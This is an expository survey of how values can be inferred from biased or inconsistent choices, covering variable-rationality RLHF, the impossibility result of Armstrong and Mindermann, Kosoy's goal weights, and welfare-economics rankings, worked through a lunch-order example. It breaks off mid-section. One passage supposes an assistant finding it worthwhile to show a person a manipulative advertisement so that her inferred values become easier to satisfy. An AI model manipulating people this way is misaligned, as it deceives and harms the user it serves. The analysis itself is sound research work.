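These results require the observer to have the right model of the bias. Assuming Boltzmann choice for a person with a systematic bias could be worse than ignoring her behaviour and keeping the prior. But knowing the kind of bias often helped, even when the observer had its strength wrong. Chan and colleagues simulated all of this behaviour because they could not check inferences about real people against known reward functions. Asking people for their reward functions might produce biased answers too.

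### Letting reliability vary

Two papers from 2026 keep the Boltzmann rule but let β vary, where β measures how reliably someone picks the better option. This avoids having to describe each bias exactly.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each human comparison its own β when they train a reward model. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training chatbots on such comparisons.) A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability b that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The comparison then gets

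β = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(c − b)))

where c is a threshold and s controls how sharply β falls as b passes it. With c = 0.5 and s = 10, for example, β is 0.95 when b is 0.2 and 0.05 when b is 0.8. The judge assesses the chosen answer and not just the question, so the choices of people who avoid a common trap keep most of their weight.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 questions designed to trigger 29 kinds of bias, such as anchoring (relying too heavily on the first piece of information). They simulated the human comparisons so that the biased answer won three times as often as the correct one. A language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training, 67.6% after training with a variable β, and about 1.8% after training with a fixed β. We should expect the drop with a fixed β, because a β that is the same for every comparison cannot change which answer wins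 most often. When the correct answer won half of the comparisons, the model was correct 82.7% of the time with a variable β and 47.9% with a fixed β.

The gain depended on how well the judge could recognise a bias. For 21 kinds of bias that it identified more than 85% of the time, the share of correct answers was more than 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For four kinds that it identified less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. The method also needed some questions with known answers to calibrate the judge and set the threshold, and questions of preference, such as what someone should want for lunch, have no known answers. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that it may be paternalistic to let a language model overrule people's stated preferences. They reply that they do so only in situations where psychologists have long shown that people choose less rationally.

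With a variable β, we can give less weight to the lunch orders at the counter, but we cannot explain them. If she values fruit more than cake, any positive β implies that she picks fruit more than half of the time, and at the counter she picks it 30% of the time. If we set β close to zero there, we infer her values almost entirely from the evening orders, as we did with the temptation term. Both methods rely on our assumption that the counter is where she chooses badly.

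A person can also be careful about one thing and careless about another. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee across a table by guiding its arm. She always keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances. They give each feature its own β, so the probability of a path is proportional to

exp(Σ βᵢwᵢfᵢ)

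where fᵢ measures feature i along the path, wᵢ is how much she values it and βᵢ is how consistently she attends to it. Only the product βᵢwᵢ matters, so her demonstrations cannot show whether she doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't thinking about it.

Their robot looks for features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if the person were attending to them. It names one such feature and asks the person for new demonstrations that take that feature into account. When it combines the two sets, it assigns the feature a low β in the old demonstrations and a high β in the new ones. In simulations, this generally recovered the rewards faster than asking about features at random.

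Twelve people then taught a real robot arm. When the robot named the feature, the quality of the paths it chose rose by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Quality fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for demonstrations without guidance and by 0.016 when it first showed people what it had learned. These changes are small, and most of the benefit of naming the feature came from knowing which β to apply. Without the separate weights, quality fell by 0.017 even when the robot named the feature. With the weights applied in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. Naming the feature also did not significantly reduce participants' workload, and only five of the twelve preferred it.

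The experimenters told participants beforehand that all four goals mattered, including keeping away from the laptop, and made sure the robot always named the right feature. The study therefore could not test whether the robot could tell someone who doesn't care about the laptop from someone who wasn't thinking about it. In simulations that included irrelevant objects, Merker and colleagues had a language model decide in advance which features a typical person would consider necessary, and the robot asked only about those. Such a robot would never ask about something that matters to its owner but not to most people.

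## The view that behaviour cannot settle values without added assumptions

To conclude that the woman values fruit, we had to assume that she goes wrong at the counter and not in the evening. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that even an observer who knew what a person would do in every possible situation could not work out what she values without assuming something about how she makes mistakes. They call this a *normative assumption*. It concerns what counts as a mistake or a value, and behaviour alone cannot confirm it.

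This problem is worse than the ambiguity that remains even when the agent is perfectly rational. Experimenters can reduce that ambiguity by watching the agent in new environments, but Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, so new environments would add no information.

### The lunch orders in reverse

In the temptation model, she values fruit more than cake by 1.39 units, and a temptation of 2.23 units pulls her towards cake at the counter. Now suppose instead that she values cake more, and that something pushes her towards fruit when she orders ahead. Perhaps she orders what she thinks she ought to want, or fails to imagine how hungry she will be at noon. Let u be the strength of that push:

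P(fruit in the evening) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βd + u)))

P(fruit at the counter) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βd))

With βd = −0.85 and u = 2.23, these formulas also give 80% and 30%. The two models imply opposite standing orders. The table shows what each arrangement is worth to her per day with β = 1, assigning zero to the food she values less.

| | Temptation at the counter | Push when ordering ahead |
|---|---|---|
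| What she values more | Fruit, by 1.39 units | Cake, by 0.85 units |
| She chooses the evening before | 1.11 | 0.17 |
| She chooses at the counter | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Standing order for fruit | 1.39 | 0 |
| Standing order for cake | 0 | 0.85 |

Any given order has the same probability under both models, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds unchanged. If the assistant considers the models equally likely today, it will still do so after seeing a thousand lunch orders.

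If we allow a bias in both settings, any value of βd can match her orders, so there are infinitely many other possibilities. She might value fruit far more than cake, with βd = 5, and feel a pull towards cake of 3.61 in the evening and 5.85 at the counter. Or she might value cake more than fruit by the same amount and feel a pull towards fruit in both settings.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

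Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner produces the policy whatever the reward function is, so the proof takes only one line.

Such a planner is absurd, so we might hope to exclude it and others like it. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three absurd pairs of planner and reward function that fit any behaviour. For simplicity, suppose that she always orders fruit in the evening and cake at the counter.

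| Planner | Reward function | What the assistant would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Does the same thing whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | No lunch is better for her than any other |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Every order she places is a mistake |

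The third pair is the second with both parts reversed. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same. We can do this to any pair, so for every reasonable account of what she values and how she falls short, there is another in which she values the exact opposite and is systematically bad at getting it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also use a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues to show how badly an assistant could go wrong. A policy's regret is how much less reward it gets than the best policy would. Whatever the assistant does, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

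Reversal explains this too. For any reward function R, the assistant's regret under R plus its regret under −R equals the gap in value between the best and worst policies under R, so at least one of them must be at least half that gap. For example, if fruit and cake can each be worth anything from −1 to 1, an assistant that always orders fruit risks a regret of 2 per lunch. One that tosses a coin each day to choose between them risks an average regret of 1, and no other rule has a lower worst case.

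This bound applies to the worst case. An assistant may do much better on average if it has good reasons to think some reward functions are more likely than others, but it cannot get those reasons from her behaviour.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

We can usually get around results like these by preferring simple explanations. Infinitely many curves pass through ten points on a graph, but if the points lie on a straight line, we expect the next one to lie on it too. Armstrong and Mindermann tried the same approach here, measuring the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both.

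If we run the planner on the reward function in any pair that fits her behaviour, we get her policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. A few lines of code turn the policy into any of the three absurd pairs, so they are about as simple as an explanation of her behaviour can be. Reversing a sensible pair adds little more than two minus signs. In the lunch example, a preference for fewer adjustable numbers rules out the models with a bias in both settings, but it doesn't separate the two models in the first table, which have two numbers each.

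The planner-reward pairs all make the same predictions about her lunches, so the harm comes only when an assistant discards the planner and maximises the reward function on its own. This is why the argument doesn't raise the same problem for physics. We could also reverse a theory in physics in two places so that the changes cancel, but a physicist who adopted the reversed theory would make the same predictions and come to no harm.

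The existence of a planner for every reward function and the regret bound are theorems, but the results about simplicity are not. They hold only in a "reasonable" programming language, one in which these conversions add at most c bits to a program, for some c that we find acceptably small. Someone could design a language in which they fail because the one-character program "0" outputs the sensible pair. Nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

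Even a small c can matter. If we halve an explanation's prior probability for every extra bit, as is standard, a ten-bit difference gives odds of 1,024 to 1. Those odds might favour the sensible pair over its opposite, but they might favour the opposite in a language with a shorter command for finding a minimum than for finding a maximum, and we learn nothing about her from which command is shorter.

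Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that it has to contain information the policy lacks, such as how far each choice falls short of the best one. For anchoring, it would have to account for why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures and individuals, and people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions. And despite a very long search, nobody has found a simple procedure for inferring values from behaviour.

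These arguments do not rule out that the sensible pair is the shortest way to generate her behaviour. If she really does have goals and plan how to reach them, a program that spells out both the goals and the planning may be the most compact description of what she does. The absurd pairs would then have to include that program and would be slightly longer. Showing that the sensible pair is complex is not enough, because her policy is complex too. I would not put much weight on the conjecture, but the argument depends on it less than it might seem to, because the reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false.

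Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. If we also count the time a program takes to run, the planner that ignores rewards is still about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three absurd pairs, but not a combination that uses one of them in half of the situations and another in the rest.

The same ambiguity makes it hard to define manipulation. Her policy includes what she would order after seeing a manipulative advertisement for cake. One explanation is that the advertisement overrode her values, and another is that she is rational throughout and values whatever she buys after seeing it. An assistant that assigns the second explanation a very low probability may still calculate that showing her the advertisement is its best option, if the values it would then attribute to her are easy enough to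 satisfy.

### Unlimited data and computing power

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes a related argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and using them to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He calls this the "easy" version of the problem because it removes every practical obstacle, but he thinks researchers have made very little progress on it.

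A perfectly accurate model of the woman would order just as she does, so making predictions more accurate, the usual way to improve a model in machine learning, is not enough to serve her better than she serves herself. The assistant must also know which of her orders to disregard, and it can learn this only from a model of her errors. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". We cannot judge an error model by its predictions, because a model that places her errors in the evening predicts exactly as well as one that places them at the counter.

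Christiano accepts that simple error models work for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational, but doubts that they will work for designing a city or running a company. He expects a full description of how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals to be about as hard to write as a complete model of human behaviour. Skalse and Abate similarly argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology.

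Christiano describes an unsolved problem but does not prove it unsolvable. Armstrong and Mindermann also hope that a few simple assumptions, together with enough data, will solve it. One candidate is to trust what people say about how they want their lives to go and treat everything else they do as possibly mistaken. In the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, Rohin Shah, who led the work on learning planners from data, called this a better model of mistakes than most but noted that it is still an assumption and could be wrong. The person who proposed it agreed that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his own life to go.

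### Evidence from inside the head

The impossibility result concerns behaviour, so we might escape it by looking at how a person makes decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has such a strong hand that Bob can beat her only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he is betting as if he holds it. She stays in, which is consistent with two exactly opposite reward functions. If she wants money, she is trusting the odds, which favour her. If she loves Bob and wants to flatter him by losing, she is trusting that his confident betting means he has the pair.

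Now suppose Alice is a computer program. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and stays in if it is below one half. Anyone who read the code could tell which version they had, provided that variables named things like "chance of winning" represent what their names suggest.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, asked Armstrong whether a complete and perfect model of the brain would help. Byrnes guessed that it would not, unless we also had a function that takes a snapshot of the brain and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. The brain contains no labels marking which is which, so a scan that showed a strong response to cake at the counter would not tell us whether she was looking forward to something she values or struggling with a craving.

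### Armstrong's programme

Armstrong proposes such a function and openly treats it as a normative assumption. He explains in the discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants* that people often picture a real or imagined situation and label some outcomes in it as better or worse than others. He counts each labelled picture as a partial preference. The woman might have one in which good health is better than bad and another in which cake is nicer than an apple. Her attitude towards her own reflexes also counts, though the reflexes themselves don't.

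The next step is to collect many partial preferences, mostly by asking short hypothetical questions, because a long conversation could give her new preferences. The method then extends each preference to situations she has never considered and weights it by how strongly she holds it, with less weight for situations far from her experience. It adds up the weighted preferences, so most conflicts end in a compromise.

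People also have preferences about their preferences, and these adjust the weights. Suppose her concern for health favours fruit by 1 unit and her enjoyment favours cake by 1.4. The sum favours cake by 0.4, but she would also like to care less about dessert. If that wish halves the weight of her enjoyment, the sum favours fruit by 0.3. If it reduces the weight by only a quarter, the sum still favours cake by 0.05. Her preferences can also concern the procedure, for example whether simple principles should count for more.

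The result is a utility function for one person at one time. Armstrong wants a utility function because he thinks it would remain more stable than other kinds of goal in a system that can modify itself. He does not claim that people have utility functions in their heads. On his account, we construct the person's utility function instead of discovering it, and different reasonable methods would give somewhat different results.

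A critic in the same discussion objected that partial preferences are no easier to identify than ordinary ones. When she imagines what a friend would like for lunch, her brain contains a labelled picture, but the labels reflect the friend's preferences, so someone has to decide which pictures reflect her own. Her pictures contain her mistakes too, so an assistant that copied them might end up with her false beliefs about nutrition. She also expected most neuroscientists to say they could not extract such pictures from a brain within ten years. Armstrong conceded that using neuroscience this way was close to science fiction for now, but thought a clear definition would still help us see when a more practical method, such as asking people, is likely to fail. Despite her objections, the critic was more optimistic about this approach than about any other way of learning values.

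In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Charlie Steiner objects that people would have to design too much of the procedure by hand. Image recognition researchers spent years designing features by hand before larger models with more computing power overtook this approach. Steiner also distrusts preferences about preferences, because people often endorse principles that would be disastrous if carried out.

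Steiner does not think that a large model trained only to predict people would solve the problem. He argues that training for prediction alone would push the model towards a lower level of description, such as cells, where there might be nothing that corresponds to a concept like "healthy". A reader replied that human brains also encode the world differently, yet people learn the values of foreigners reasonably well. Steiner answered that people who agree about everyday cases can still disagree widely about unfamiliar ones.

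### Assumptions that people share

People judge one another's values all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the impossibility result applies to people too, so people must rely on shared assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. One such assumption, which most people would accept, is that being drunk impairs judgement. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice" because we could extract these assumptions from people and build them into a machine.

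The assumptions are hard to obtain because we would have to infer them from people, who also make mistakes. If I think you want fruit but would change my mind after more thought, a machine that copied my present judgement would copy my error. To correct it, the machine would need a model of how I go wrong. Armstrong agrees that extracting the assumptions is no easier than extracting partial preferences, but he considers neither task impossible.

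Shared assumptions may also help least in the cases where we need them most. The judges in Evans and colleagues' third experiment split almost evenly over whether the walker preferred the café to the doughnut shop. Most people would agree that the woman likes both fruit and cake, but might well disagree about whether her evening orders or her counter orders show what she really wants.

### Goals that are hard to achieve by accident

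Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, has a reply that uses only behaviour. A person who reliably achieves something difficult is probably trying to achieve it. Kosoy therefore favours utility functions that are simple to describe but on which few policies would do as well as the person does. In simplified form, the weight of a utility function U is

w(U) = 2^(−C(U)) / P(a random policy does at least as well on U)

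where C(U) is the length in bits of the shortest description of U, and a policy is more likely to come up at random if its description is short.

Suppose a person's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, a goal takes 100 bits, and no policy shorter than 900 bits achieves the goal as well as the person does. The weights are then roughly as follows.

| Utility function | Bits needed to describe it | Chance that a random policy does as well | Weight |
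|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Almost none | 1 | 1 |
| 1 for whatever the person does | 1,000 | 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1 |
| −1 for whatever the person does | 1,000 | 1 | 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| The goal | 100 | 2⁻⁹⁰⁰ | 2⁸⁰⁰ |
| The opposite of the goal | 100 | Close to 1 | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ |

The goal beats its own opposite and the reward functions of all three absurd pairs. A reward for doing whatever the person does is very hard to earn by accident, but it takes just as many bits to describe, so the two effects cancel.

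The method assumes that people are better than chance at getting what they value. This assumption is plausible but still normative. Under it, if someone smokes every day but wants to quit, their smoking counts as evidence that they value smoking. The choice of programming language matters again, because it determines which goals are simple and which policies are likely.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a related measure that builds on maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. It measures how well we can predict an agent's behaviour by assuming that the agent is optimising a given utility function. In the paper's example, a mouse moves left when the cheese is on the left and right when it is on the right, and the candidate utility function depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese. The researcher has to choose this restriction, which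 rules out a utility function that rewards the mouse for moving in whichever direction it happens to move. A mouse that always avoids the cheese can also get the highest score, so we need a further assumption to tell a goal from its opposite.

Kosoy's method is much less decisive about the lunch orders, because a random policy can match them fairly easily. Suppose a random policy has one probability of ordering fruit ahead in the evening and another of ordering it at the counter, each drawn uniformly from 0 to 100%. Then 40.5% of random policies produce at least as much fruit as hers, and 59.5% produce at least as much cake. Only 12.5% do at least as well as she does at getting fruit when she orders ahead and cake when she orders at the counter.

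If all three goals are equally simple, the weights give a probability of 20% to fruit, 14% to cake and 66% to the mixed goal. If the mixed goal takes two more bits to describe than the others, the probabilities become 40% for fruit, 27% for cake and 33% for the mixed goal. The answer therefore depends on whether we think she could care about the time of an order for its own sake, and we cannot learn that from her orders.

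## The view that only choices stable across contexts count

Most of the methods so far need an assumption about the woman's errors to establish whether she values fruit or cake more. Behavioural welfare economists, who study how to judge policies for people whose choices depend on context, have proposed ranking two options only if the person chooses the same one in every context, and otherwise leaving the question open. This approach requires fewer assumptions than the others but yields fewer conclusions.

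### A ranking with gaps

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe each choice situation by a pair (X, d), where X is the set of options on offer and d is the context. C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to choose there. They write x P* y, meaning that x is better than y, if

y ∉ C(X, d) for every admissible (X, d) in which X contains both x and y

In other words, she never chooses y when she could have had x.

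Suppose, for simplicity, that she always orders fruit in the evening and always takes cake at the counter. She chooses each over the other in some context, so neither ranks above the other. If the cafeteria also sells a stale sandwich that she never takes when fruit or cake is available, fruit and cake both rank above it, so the assistant can rule out the sandwich without knowing β or whether temptation acts at the counter. To rank fruit against cake, the assistant has to exclude one of the contexts. Fruit ranks higher if it excludes the counter, and cake does if it excludes the evening.

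She actually ordered cake on two of the ten evenings, so even without the counter orders we cannot say that she never chooses cake over fruit. To rank fruit higher, we would have to treat those two orders as slips, which brings back the assumption of random error. We also cannot establish "never" from any finite record. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of ordering cake each evening will order none in ten evenings 35% of the time. Bernheim and Rangel assume that we already know what the person would choose in every situation, whether from data or from a model of behaviour.

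Leaving two options unranked is different from ranking them as equally good. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler in which students put a price on a coffee mug. The median was $3.12 among students who chose between the mug and money, and $7.12 among students who already had the mug and could sell it. Suppose one person had both valuations, one in each situation. The mug would rank above $3 and below $8, but we could not rank it against $4 or $6. If being unranked meant being equally good, the mug would be as good as $4 and as good as $6, so $4 would be as good as $6, which is false.

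Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule can rank more pairs without sometimes overruling a choice. If another rule put x above y where theirs does not, there would be an admissible situation in which the person chooses y although x is available, and that choice would be a mistake under the other rule. They also prove that their ranking approaches the ordinary one as the effects of context shrink.

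Some of the gaps are surprising. Suppose that, offered two foods at a time, she picks fruit over cake, cake over soup and soup over fruit. Offered all three, she picks fruit. Fruit then ranks above cake and cake above soup, but fruit and soup are unranked because she has chosen each when the other was available. The relation never contains a cycle, but here it is not strictly a partial ordering, which would require fruit to rank above soup. The relation is a partial ordering if her choices in each context maximise some utility function and every menu can occur in every context. One option then ranks above another exactly when all of these utility functions assign it higher utility.

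### Which contexts are admissible

The rule requires distinguishing an option from its context. Otherwise "fruit ordered in the evening" and "fruit ordered at the counter" would be different options. Her choices would no longer conflict, but the assistant couldn't use them, because it can only provide "fruit ordered by the assistant". Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would stay the same if someone else made the decision. A red car is still red if someone else picks it, so colour is part of the option. The time when she decides does not carry over to another person's decision, so it is part of the context.

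They would exclude a context if there is evidence, which can come from psychology or neuroscience, that people misunderstand their options in it. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look only to the left before stepping into the road, when the traffic is coming from the right, but this doesn't show that they want to be hit. The person's remaining choices still determine the ranking.

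We have no such evidence about the lunches, since at either hour she presumably knows what fruit and cake are. Bernheim and Rangel discuss someone who reverses her choice as the moment of consumption approaches, and note that we can defend either choice. She may be free of temptation when she chooses in advance, but perhaps people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is close. Choices alone cannot settle which view is right. We could ask her which orders the assistant should follow, but her answer would itself be a choice made in advance. Counting her choices does not help either, because she might eat at the counter far more often than she orders ahead and still choose better when she orders ahead.

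### What the ranking leaves out

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, independently developed a very similar framework, in which A is the set of options and f is the "frame", their word for context. Their ranking uses only choices between two options, so x ranks above y if she picks x from the pair in every frame. Because it ignores larger menus, it ranks at least as many pairs as P* does, but it can contain a cycle, as it would with fruit, cake and soup.

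Ranking options only by choices that stay the same across contexts can lose a lot of information. Suppose a person multiplies the appeal of each food by the number of advertisements for it and picks the food with the higher product. If fruit has an appeal of 3 and cake an appeal of 1, she takes cake only when it has more than three times as many advertisements. Enough advertising can make her choose either food, so neither ranks above the other. But an observer who counted the advertisements and saw her take fruit when cake had twice as many could infer that fruit appeals to her at least twice as much.

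In another of their examples, a person considers only the options she notices. Suppose she notices cake first but prefers fruit when she looks at both. She takes cake when she is rushed and fruit when she is not, so the rule leaves the pair unranked. It would do the same if she noticed fruit first and preferred cake. To tell these two cases apart, we need to know how much attention she paid and have a theory of how attention affects her choice, but the rule was appealing because it needed no such theory. Salant and Rubinstein also have reservations about treating these rankings as measures of well-being, because what people choose and what is good for them are in principle independent.

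### People who follow the default

For either ranking, we need to know how the same person chooses in different contexts, but in most data each person chooses only once. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show what we can still learn about a group from such data.

Suppose an employer offers two plans, A and B, and picks each employee's default at random. When A is the default, 70% choose it, and when B is the default, 40% choose A. Goldin and Reck assume that the default does not change which plan a person prefers, and that anyone who would choose the same plan under either default prefers that plan. If defaults also only ever attract people, anyone who rejects a default would have chosen the same plan without it. We can then divide the employees into three groups:

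| Group | Share of employees | How many prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose A | 40% | All |
| Always choose B | 30% | None |
| Follow the default | 30% | Unknown |

Anywhere from none to all of the followers may prefer A, so between 40% and 70% of all employees prefer it. Among the consistent choosers, the share is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.30), or about 57%.

The range is much wider if some people always choose the option that isn't the default. The same data would fit a workforce in which 10% always choose A, nobody always chooses B, 60% follow the default and 30% reject it. We would know the preferences of only one employee in ten, and the share who prefer A could be anything from 10% to 100%.

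To get a single figure, we could assume that people who follow the default are as likely to prefer A as people who choose consistently. Then 57% of the whole workforce prefers A. Goldin and Reck warn that this assumption will often fail, because people are more likely to reject a default when the choice matters a lot to them. If those who prefer A care more about the choice than those who prefer B, they will be overrepresented among the consistent choosers, and 57% will be too high.

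An experiment could narrow the range without this assumption. Suppose a simpler form stops some people from following the default and has no other effect. With this form, 65% choose A when it is the default and 55% when it is not, so 55% always choose A and 35% always choose B. The form has made another 20% of employees consistent, and three quarters of them chose A. The remaining 10% still follow the default, so the share of all employees who prefer A must lie between 55% and 65%.

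Goldin and Reck applied their method to a large American firm that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan by default in 1998. Enrollment was 49.1% before the change and 85.9% after it.

| Assumption about the employees | Share who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|
| Some may reject whatever the default is | 35–100% |
| Defaults only attract | 49–86% |
| Also, followers are no keener to enrol than consistent choosers | 49–78% |
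| Also, followers and consistent choosers are equally keen | 78% |
| Also, they are equally keen if they match in income, age, sex and race | 75% |
| Also, within such groups, only how much is at stake determines who follows | 69% |

Every row uses the same data. In demographic groups where fewer people followed the default, more of the consistent choosers preferred to enrol. This pattern suggests that the true share is lower than 78%.

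None of these assumptions corrects for mistakes that people make under both defaults. If an employee declines the pension under either default because she gives too little weight to her old age, Goldin and Reck's method counts her as preferring not to enrol. P* has the same weakness, because a choice can be stable across contexts and still be a mistake.

We can apply the method to the lunch orders by treating each day as a separate person. If ordering ahead can only push her towards fruit, she would choose fruit at either hour on 30% of days and cake at either hour on 20%. On the remaining 50%, her choice depends on the hour. She therefore prefers fruit on between 30% and 80% of all days, and on 60% of the days when the hour makes no difference.

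### The inner rational agent

When we estimate what people who follow a default really prefer, we assume that they have a preference to find. Infante and colleagues criticise this assumption in a wider body of work that treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. They call this approach "preference purification", a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. In their view, it treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that causes errors, and removing the errors is supposed to reveal the agent's consistent preferences. But nobody has given a psychological account of how this inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

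They give the example of Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which is more prominent on a cafeteria counter. They then imagine a Joe with the same feelings but perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may still be unable to say which is better overall, because there may be no correct way to weigh health against enjoyment. He would feel drawn to whichever food is more prominent, and taking it would not be an error of reasoning, so his choices could depend on the display just as the real Joe's do. He could invent a fixed preference if we insisted on one, but we would learn nothing about the real Joe from it.

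Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as a household paying more than it needs to for the same electricity. We can rank electricity tariffs by price whatever the household's tastes are, but we have no comparable way to rank fruit and cake.

Defenders of purification have several replies. Hausman does not claim that sound reasoning must rank every pair of options, and in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), a reply to his comments, Infante and colleagues acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. If purified preferences need only fit together, we do not have to imagine an inner agent who reasons its way to them. This answers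 the psychological objection. But always ranking fruit first is as coherent as always ranking cake first, so we still need another reason to attribute one ranking to her.

Bernheim's *Behavioral Welfare Economics* avoids the problem differently, by defining welfare in terms of choice itself, with no claim about the objectives behind it. P* therefore needs no inner agent as long as we admit every context. Infante and colleagues call that version "rather unhelpful" and count the exclusion of suspect contexts as a form of purification. In the example of the two plans, the objection applies to a single figure for the whole workforce but not to the 57% among consistent choosers. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that anyone who thinks inconsistent choosers have no preference worth measuring should limit the analysis to consistent ones.

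### A set without probabilities

Even if we cannot rank fruit and cake, we can list the value systems that remain possible, which is different from giving each one an equal probability. The two models of her bias fit the lunch orders equally well. If temptation acts at the counter, a fruit lunch is worth 1.39 units more to her than a cake lunch. If something pushes her towards fruit in the evening, a cake lunch is worth 0.85 units more. With equal probabilities, a standing order for fruit is worth 0.70 units a day on average and one for cake 0.43, so the assistant should order fruit. If the temptation model has a probability of one third, the averages are 0.46 for fruit and 0.57 for cake, so the assistant should order cake.

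The answer changes at a probability of 38%. We cannot tell from her orders whether the probability is above or below that, so if the assistant has no other evidence, its decision depends entirely on its prior. Leaving the ranking incomplete is then more honest, since a precise probability would suggest knowledge that nobody has.

Probabilities are more useful when her choices do bear on the question. Suppose she took fruit on 99 days out of 100 in both settings. Under any plausible model of random error, we would be confident that she prefers fruit. But P* leaves the pair unranked because she sometimes took cake, just as it would if she had taken cake half the time.

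A posterior usually becomes more concentrated as choices come in, whereas admitting more contexts can remove rankings from P* but never add any. Bernheim and Rangel concede that if we admitted every conceivable context, choices might conflict so often that they would be almost useless as a guide. Leaving some lunches unranked may be honest, but the assistant still has to order one, so it needs a further rule for choosing between them, such as taking the one with the least bad worst case.

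## The view that the data hold several value systems

On the views so far, the variation in the lunch orders is random error, bias or a reason to leave fruit and cake unranked. The record may instead mix several value systems. A reward model trained on thousands of raters mixes the values of different people, and the woman's twenty orders may mix different aims of her own. Fitting a single reward function to such data gives some kind of average. Several research groups argue that the observer should represent the spread of values instead.

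### What the average is

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the reward model's inputs. In anonymous data, the rater's identity is hidden context. The rater's goal is too, and so is the hour at which the woman ordered, if nobody recorded it. The term also includes biases and random errors, so it covers much more than wording or timing.

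The reward of an option a now also depends on the hidden context z, so we write it as u(a, z). But an ordinary reward model can give each option only one score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, a reward model fitted with the Boltzmann rule ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an option wins when someone compares it with another. The Borda count is also an old voting rule, in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it.

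Suppose ten colleagues have to share one lunch order. Six rank cake over fruit and fruit over soup. The other four rank fruit over soup and soup over cake.

| | Points from each of the six | Points from each of the four | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Fruit | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Soup | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

Fruit comes first, although most of the colleagues prefer cake. A reward model fitted to these rankings scores fruit 0.31 above cake, which implies that 58% of the colleagues would choose fruit over cake, but only 40% would. Fruit comes first only because soup is on the menu, even though nobody ranks soup first. Without soup, cake wins by six to four.

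Ordering fruit is defensible, since nobody ranks it last and four people rank cake last. But whoever trained the reward model may not have known they were choosing a voting rule. Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If three of the six cake-lovers claim to rank soup above fruit, fruit drops to 1.1 points and cake wins.

The rule can also fail to reflect how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot for school students, most of them well-off. Users who don't need a grant for low-income students would rather read about something else, so the reward model learns to score answers higher when they leave the grant out. If 80% of users lose one unit by reading about it and 20% gain twenty, mentioning the grant is worth 3.2 units on average but loses four comparisons out of five. It would lose just as many if the poorer students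 gained only two units, and then leaving it out would be better on average. Even with unlimited comparisons like these, no method can always recover the order of the options' average values. The rule does rank options by average value if hidden context affects every option independently and in the same way, as simple random error does.

### Predicting a distribution of scores

Distributional preference learning gives each option a distribution of scores. In one version, the distribution is a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. To predict a comparison, the model draws one score for each option and picks the higher:

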